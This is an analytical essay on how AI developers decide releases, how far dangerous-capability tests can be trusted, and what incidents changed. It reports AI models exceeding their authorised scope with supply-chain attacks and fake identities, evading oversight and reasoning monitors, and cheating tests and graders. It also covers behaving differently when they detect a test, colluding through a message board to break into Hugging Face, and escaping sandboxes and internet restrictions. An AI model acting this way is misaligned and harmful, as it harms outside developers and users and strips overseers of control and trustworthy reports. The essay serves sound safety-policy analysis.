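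Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

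Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

This is mainly an alignment finding, although the older models may have attacked less often partly because they were worse at hacking. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks in the real world.

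OpenAI knew about these attacks before the release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card OpenAI published at launch described them, but the launch announcement left them out. The announcement did include OpenAI's own test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra stayed within its authorisation.

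The two results don't contradict each other, because a model may behave well in a situation like that break-in and badly in others. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to the model's training and to the incident. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to AISI's post directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) responds in general terms that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. AISI agrees that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so customers should see it much less often than in 29.2% of comparable tasks. But AISI also said that isolation and monitoring may be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. Monitoring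 may already be getting less reliable. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, monitors that read only its written reasoning caught less than 11% of what they should have, compared with nearly all of it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the day AISI published its results, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a fault of the same general kind, but it kept selling GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, but withdrawing a model that customers already use is also far more expensive than cancelling an unreleased upgrade. A finding is therefore more likely to change the decision if it comes before the launch.

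AISI's results on its hardest cyber range came out two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model broke into the simulated network, which AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

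According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky cyber assistance. This is a fair answer about ordinary users, but it means the public's safety depends on the safeguards, which the cyber range test did not cover. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling other organisations to reconsider their own defences.

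### Shortened tests and late reports

The launches above followed a fair amount of testing, but in other cases developers have reportedly cut testing short to keep to a date. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet the May launch date its leaders had set. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

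In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true, since a computer can run many tests overnight, but automation helps less when experts have to spend weeks working with a model to find out what it can do.

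A product can also change while outsiders are testing it. During SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the model apparently stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after one short step. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, which does not mention a repeat of the affected tests.

Developers have published some safety reports only after releasing the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, when the model was already on the market. The second case is milder because Anthropic had already published the model's *System Card* (2026), and only the more detailed report was late. A late report doesn't show that the developer skipped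 the tests, but outsiders can't object before launch to results they haven't seen.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, published on thezvi, argues that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that the process behind the decision was breaking down and could not be relied on to produce the right decision on Claude Opus 5.

### Why the dates held

When worrying results didn't delay a release, the most important reason was probably that the safeguards were ready. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not tests showed that this was necessary. It paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers while they were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the work on safeguards could therefore be done while Claude Opus 4 was still in development. OpenAI had similar advance warning in cybersecurity. In its November 2025 system card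 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in the near future, and GPT-5.3-Codex followed less than three months later.

Ready safeguards also remove a reason to finish testing before release. Anthropic observed that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to work out whether they have crossed it. A developer without safeguards would have to wait for the answer. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold and applied the matching safeguards, so it could release the model and finish the assessment afterwards.

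The developers' own leaders also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can revise the rules. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticizes a 2026 change to Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people make such weapons, and now covers only those that could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. He says the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and objects that the model's system card calls the change a clarification. The narrower definition may describe the danger better, but it also makes a model that helps weapon-makers in some other way easier to release.

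A fixed launch date puts pressure on everyone who has to make these judgements. If the Post's account is right, GPT-4o is the clearest example, because the tests had to fit the date. There is no such evidence for the launches with new safeguards. Developers may have kept those dates because they refused to move them or because nothing in the results required a delay.

Finally, the people who decide on a release have reasons not to wait. If a launch slips, a company's leaders have to explain the lost sales to investors and the missed date to customers. If the model turns out to be harmless, as most models probably will, they can't show that waiting achieved anything. Even an executive acting in good faith who finds the evidence unclear will tend to release the model because that costs the company less, and safeguards that are already built make that choice easier to defend. thezvi makes a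 related complaint about testing in general, that the major developers already test their models before release, but this doesn't mean the results constrain them.

### "A similar model is already available"

A developer may also argue that releasing a model adds little danger because an equally capable one already exists. Anthropic used versions of this argument in three system cards in 2026. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic wrote much the same about Claude Sonnet 5, comparing it with the company's larger models. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release.

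In its strongest form, this argument is good. If attackers can already use Fable 5, withholding an equally capable Opus 5 with equally good safeguards would somewhat disadvantage customers and barely slow the attackers down. Testing every new model as if nothing like it existed would also take testers' effort away from models that really are new.

However, a new model has to be compared with one that the public can already use. In May 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners had. A new model could be less capable than Mythos Preview and still give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. Opus 4.8 may have been too far behind Mythos Preview for this to matter, but being no more capable than a company's best model is not enough to show that a model is safe for general release.

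The safeguards have to be comparable too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general release, passed 48.6%. If GPT-5.5's filters stopped most attackers from using those skills, releasing Mythos Preview without filters would still have added a lot of risk, so Anthropic could have gained from continuing to restrict it even though GPT-5.5 was already public.

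The most serious problem is that small steps add up. Suppose each new model is 5% more capable than the last. A developer can truthfully say each time that the new model adds little to what is already available, yet after 15 such releases the latest model is about twice as capable as the first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it wrote that each recent increase in its models' biological capability might look minor in isolation, but that together such increases could take a model past the High threshold. It therefore applied the safeguards even though the agent was an incremental improvement.

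Developers can also justify a release despite worrying results by pointing to a competitor's model. If OpenAI and Anthropic each pointed to the other's latest model, neither would ever have to hold back a model. One remedy would be to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do without AI.

### Is an on-time release a failure?

Developers can reasonably reply that the if-then commitments were meant to make companies prepare early, and that a delay may even mean a company prepared badly.

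The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune said that releasing the model without such protections would have been deeply irresponsible. Public use can also improve safeguards, because developers learn how real attackers try to get round them.

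The invented example from earlier shows when this defence works. After a positive result, the model had about a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a delay to add safeguards cost $300m and averted 75% of the harm. Suppose instead that safeguards averting 70% are ready on launch day, so a delay to improve them would avert only another 5%. That is worth about $30m to the developer with $2bn at stake, far less than the delay costs, so it should release the model. If society's total loss would be $20bn, the delay is worth $296m to society, which is still slightly less than it costs, so releasing on time is also the right decision for society, or close to it.

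But suppose the safeguards are weaker than the developer thinks and avert only 50% of the harm. Waiting until they avert 75% would then be worth about $1.5bn to society but only $148m to the developer, which would still lose money by waiting. The developer would therefore release the model even if it knew how weak the safeguards were.

| Harm averted by safeguards at launch | Value of the delay to the developer | Value to society | Cost of the delay |
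|---|---|---|---|
| None | $444m | $4.4bn | $300m |
| 50% | $148m | $1.5bn | $300m |
| 70% | $30m | $296m | $300m |

Whether an on-time release was a failure therefore depends mostly on how well the safeguards worked, and in all of these launches the developer judged that itself. Safeguards also can't fully replace a delay. Once a model is public, attackers can take their time looking for jailbreaks, and filters on customers' requests don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights. A delay lets the developer finish its tests and fix the problems they reveal before any attacker has the model.

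The developers' case would be stronger if they also waited when their safeguards fell short. Anthropic says it has done this at least once, when it paused new releases in November 2026.

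## How far can tests be trusted to find a danger in time?

A developer that uses a test to decide whether to delay a model or add safeguards is relying on the test to find any danger while there is still time to act. Evaluators can prove that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but proving that it can't is much harder. Models also improve so quickly now that even a correct result can be out of date within months.

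### Why failure doesn't prove inability

A model may fail to break into a test network because it lacks the skill, because the evaluators did not use it well, or simply by chance.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to quantify. If a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%. So after 20 straight failures, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 14% of the time, and with fewer attempts that limit would be higher.

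| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its 32-step network attack. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But its overall estimate combines more than a hundred tasks, so it is more certain than the first row suggests.

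A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 runs of a test, yet someone who used it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

These figures also cover only the elicitation methods that the evaluators tried, and repeating a test with the same methods would not reveal what a model can do with better ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. One benchmark tested it on a common type of memory flaw, and it exploited only 5% of them. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

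Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. That seems right for a model near a threshold, but too strong if it means that we can learn nothing from failures. Better software would not have enabled text-davinci-003, the model that Barnes's team tested, to survive on the internet by itself. Failures are reassuring when a model falls far short on easy tasks, but the best models of 2026 rarely fail that badly on them.

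How much a missed ability matters also depends on who would use it. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, even if they don't find its true limit. They have some advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training. They can probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service, and they lose the advantage if someone steals the weights. A model pursuing its own goals is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

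### Does the warning come before the danger?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe because it failed tests for dangerous abilities. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, chosen valid proxy tasks, and drawn out the model's abilities well enough. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might eventually justify these assumptions for human misuse, with help from experts in each field, but don't see how anyone could justify them for a model acting on its own. Such a model might notice routes to harm that people had missed.

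Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to go on and train a better model. That requires harder versions of the same three assumptions, now about abilities the next model might have, and four more:

- Certain warning signs always appear before the dangerous ability does.
- The gap between the two is large enough, and tests frequent enough, for evaluators to notice.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and training methods as well as more computing power.
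- Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

The assumption about the gap matters most to anyone who hopes that tests will delay a release in time. It fails if the gap is so small that a model crosses it between two tests, or if there is no gap because a single improvement produces both the warning sign and the dangerous ability. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how a single improvement could do this without further training. If an alarm had been set at 20% and the danger had begun at 60%, one software change would have carried the model past both.

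Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. By their own account, nobody can yet justify the assumptions about warning signs, so a strict version of this rule would stop the development of more capable models. Some people would welcome that, but it goes much further than a disclosure rule. Publishing the assumptions without the automatic halt would take developers little effort and give critics something specific to check.

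### What six months between tests allows

METR's time horizon is a rough way to measure how fast a model could cross such a gap. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) in six months, the interval between rounds of testing that Anthropic adopted in 2024.

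| Time between tests | Growth if the time horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

A developer can use this to work out where to set its alarm. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. If the developer tests every six months, it has to set the alarm at about 14 hours, because a model just below 14 hours could reach 40 by the next test. If it also wants four months to build safeguards without interrupting its work, it has to set the alarm at about 7 hours.

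Developers' margins are hard to check against these figures. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discussed a "safety buffer" explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's later one relied on it implicitly. On the four-month trend, Anthropic's longer testing interval raised the growth that could go unseen between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. At the same time, the company dropped the numerical margin meant to cover that growth.

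METR, an outside evaluator, has come closer to stating a margin. In 2025, it judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It then treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as a low-risk incremental step. A developer can use this judgment to see how much further it can go before it needs new tests, provided that progress stays incremental.

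Progress at Anthropic may have become faster than that, since METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. These scores come from a different index, so they don't mean that the time horizon now doubles every two months, but the table's right-hand column is no longer far-fetched. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a developer that tested only every six months could leave some models untested.

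A reassuring result can quickly go out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for automated research, which is producing two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the true speed-up by October could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic may have been right in August and reached the threshold soon afterwards, or it may still be below it, and even METR, with unusually good access, couldn't tell which.

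Evidence also suggests that the time horizon exaggerates what models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast improvement, but it means the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours, well below recent results on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them badly overestimate the length of real tasks that models can complete, and that the gap is growing.

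He is probably right about research, where success is often hard to define. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a program can check at once whether an exploit works, and models have improved most at tasks that can be checked this way. A developer could reasonably use the four-month trend for cyberattacks and a slower one for work that depends on judgement.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin stated as a multiple of task length calls for caution, because it can represent a lot of progress or very little,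 depending on where the model starts.

### Three answers for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain these measurements have become. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The model's score depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

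| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. One could defend the first as a measure of ordinary work, since a programmer who steals the answer hasn't written the program. But someone worried about cyberattacks may care more that the model found and exploited a flaw nobody had pointed out, and a score of zero doesn't record that. To assess cyberattack risk, evaluators would do better to report the cheating separately than to choose one number.

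METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but the test METR had set out to run contributed little to it. A trend is also least reliable for judging whether a model has departed from it.

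The shortage of long tasks causes similar trouble even when models don't cheat. To estimate a model's time horizon, evaluators need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its time horizon could only be estimated as between 5 and 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress, which is wider than any plausible safety margin. In May 2026, METR began to warn that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

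The human times that define the scale are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The uncorrected horizons may therefore make models look more capable than they are.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. That is mildly reassuring about automated research, but it also means people still have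 to invent the harder tests, and models may solve those immediately, as they did AISI's toughest network.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and more attempts and longer tasks don't help with that. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters for the task. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that detecting a test made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

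Newer models show the same problem. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. AISI suspected it in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. These reports don't use a common measure, so it's unclear how fast the problem is growing.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, threatens alignment tests most directly. A model can look good on an alignment test just by behaving well during it, but it can distort a dangerous-capability evaluation only by deliberately doing worse than it could. Barnett and Thiergart discuss fine-tuning as a way to make such a model show its real ability. They think this might work for known skills, such as exploiting familiar software flaws, but not for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody could supply the training examples.

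METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a sensible reading, but it means that even a very good alignment result may not be a reason to release a model, although a bad one is a reason to delay. METR says that without deep access to a developer's internal systems, ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour.

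### Tests that exaggerate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models do very well on written biology questions, and in AISI's study they helped non-experts write feasible virus protocols. Carrying out such a protocol takes practical skill that written tests don't measure.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, which included Claude Opus 4 and, towards the end, GPT-5, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

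Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But more of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without it), and they got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

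The result is decent evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 could not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to finish. It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but there were so few successes that chance could obscure a large effect. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 630 people, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

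The average novice also does not represent the worst case. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the greatest risk from the best models. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. A more skilful user might have done better, and it takes only one successful group to cause a disaster.

The trial suggests that a high score on a written biology test is a reason for caution in release decisions but does not show that a model can guide a novice through the work. The stricter biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 may have been unnecessary against novices, but the trial is too small to show this.

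The results also came too late to help with those launches. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and they were published in February 2026, after developers had released better models. The most realistic tests are slow, so they are more useful for checking whether quick tests are valid than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

### What would make the results more trustworthy

Better elicitation would make a model's failure on a test more informative. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning. METR normally tries out different supporting software on a small set of tasks before running a larger, separate set, and then checks for cheating and for attempts that ran out of computing budget. METR says this typically takes at least one to two weeks, longer than the few days OpenAI reportedly gave some testers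 in 2025. Evaluators could also report the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with the failures, so that readers don't conclude that the model is incapable of a task just because it never succeeded in testing.

Testing during training would shorten how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. With monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, a model's time horizon could grow only about 1.2-fold between tests. Testing during training would also help with dangers that exist before public release, such as theft of the weights. But a good result halfway through training doesn't show that the finished model is safe, because later training and better software add abilities. If a warning sign and the danger appear at the same time, frequent tests will reveal the danger sooner but won't give advance warning.

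Giving outsiders access helps because a developer has an interest in the result, but outsiders may not be free to publish what they learn. METR notes that OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR had secured the right to say when a redaction affected its findings, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

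Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access close to an employee's. This will let them see more than evaluators who receive only a finished model, but everyone else will have to rely on their account of what they saw. By contrast, METR publishes the data behind its time horizons, so Fithian could check the data himself when he doubted that equal multiples of hours meant equal progress.

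## What have public demonstrations and real incidents changed?

Someone who doesn't know a test, such as a lawmaker, can't easily tell whether a model completing 22 of its 32 steps is alarming. A demonstration avoids this problem by showing a model doing something anyone can recognise as dangerous, such as breaking into a company's systems or deceiving its user.

In *Ways to buy time*, Larsen and colleagues hoped that demonstrations of alignment failures would reach the researchers who build advanced AI. Many of these researchers had already heard the theoretical arguments for worrying about it, and some wanted evidence from real models. A compelling demonstration might also persuade a developer to call off the launch of a catastrophically dangerous system. Larsen and colleagues thought that five or more teams could usefully work on such demonstrations. They also agreed with much of a warning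 from habryka, who thought that trying to fit arguments about AI risk into the format of machine-learning papers had confused many people. Demonstrations could also confuse people, since viewers may remember what the model did but forget the unusual conditions in which it did it.

Estimates of how much demonstrations change people's minds are mostly guesswork. No published experiment seems to have shown some people a demonstration of a dangerous capability and others only a score, then compared their views on releasing the model. Researchers could fairly easily run one on the public. By the standard sample-size formula, about 390 people in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in support for a delay. But too few executives decide on releases to run the experiment on them, so the best evidence about executives is what they did after seeing a demonstration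 or learning of an accident.

### Three staged demonstrations

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company deliberately trained an Opus-class model to behave badly, using 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, because the model earns its reward without doing the task. Anthropic then gave the model simulated cyber exercises in which another AI model invented the result of every action, so nothing could reach a real computer.

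The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Before the extra training, the model did nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The audience was mainly other researchers, for whom Anthropic published a longer technical account. The experiment doesn't seem to have delayed any release. Anthropic took the result as support for its view that cleaning up its training environments that spring was a major reason its products behaved better. That may be true, but the experiment shows only that a lot of cheating in training can make a model dangerous, not how much the clean-up helped.

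Anthropic also re-enacted a real accident. During an earlier cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the re-enactment, the model again faced an exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

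The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it's unclear what they would do to a real target. Anthropic added exercises like this to its testing before release, a documented change in policy. It doesn't seem to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of the 30% figure. It argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, and that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three accidents it had studied most closely.

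Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI staged a demonstration with a more reassuring result. It gave models difficult tasks and placed within their reach decoy targets that they had no permission to touch. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of comparable tests, a little above the figure OpenAI gave at launch, while Astra stayed within its task. OpenAI was addressing customers and critics. Developers can stage demonstrations to support a launch, just as other people stage them in the hope of delaying one.

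### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cyber evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat. Over the next few days a large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate on a shared message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.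 In their reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in to help the group.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, 700 is at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined. A staged test of one agent at a time couldn't have revealed this, because the behaviour depended on the agents finding one another. Wijk and colleagues also judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time.

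Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI didn't know about it until a week after it happened. In August OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every test in which models used tools.

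### What the developers stopped

OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

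OpenAI's announcement of 18 August cited both the incident and the early test results for Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, as reasons for these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. The immediate halt was clearly a response to the break-in. The hold on the largest run could have been a response to the break-in or the test results, and OpenAI itself may not have separated the two.

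According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. But it kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. The unreleased model may have behaved worse, since Wijk and colleagues describe an internal model in the evaluation as highly persistent. OpenAI also had no customers to lose by deactivating a model it hadn't released.

A much smaller incident led to a broader pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It first tested the route by asking the chatbot for the capital of France. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and a person had to stop it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and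 said it would not resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The press did not agree on what caused the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI itself pointed to the chatbot incident. But that incident was already five days old, so the bad publicity may have affected the timing or breadth of the pause.

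OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. The Associated Press says OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September. If the wider pause began only then, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

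The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

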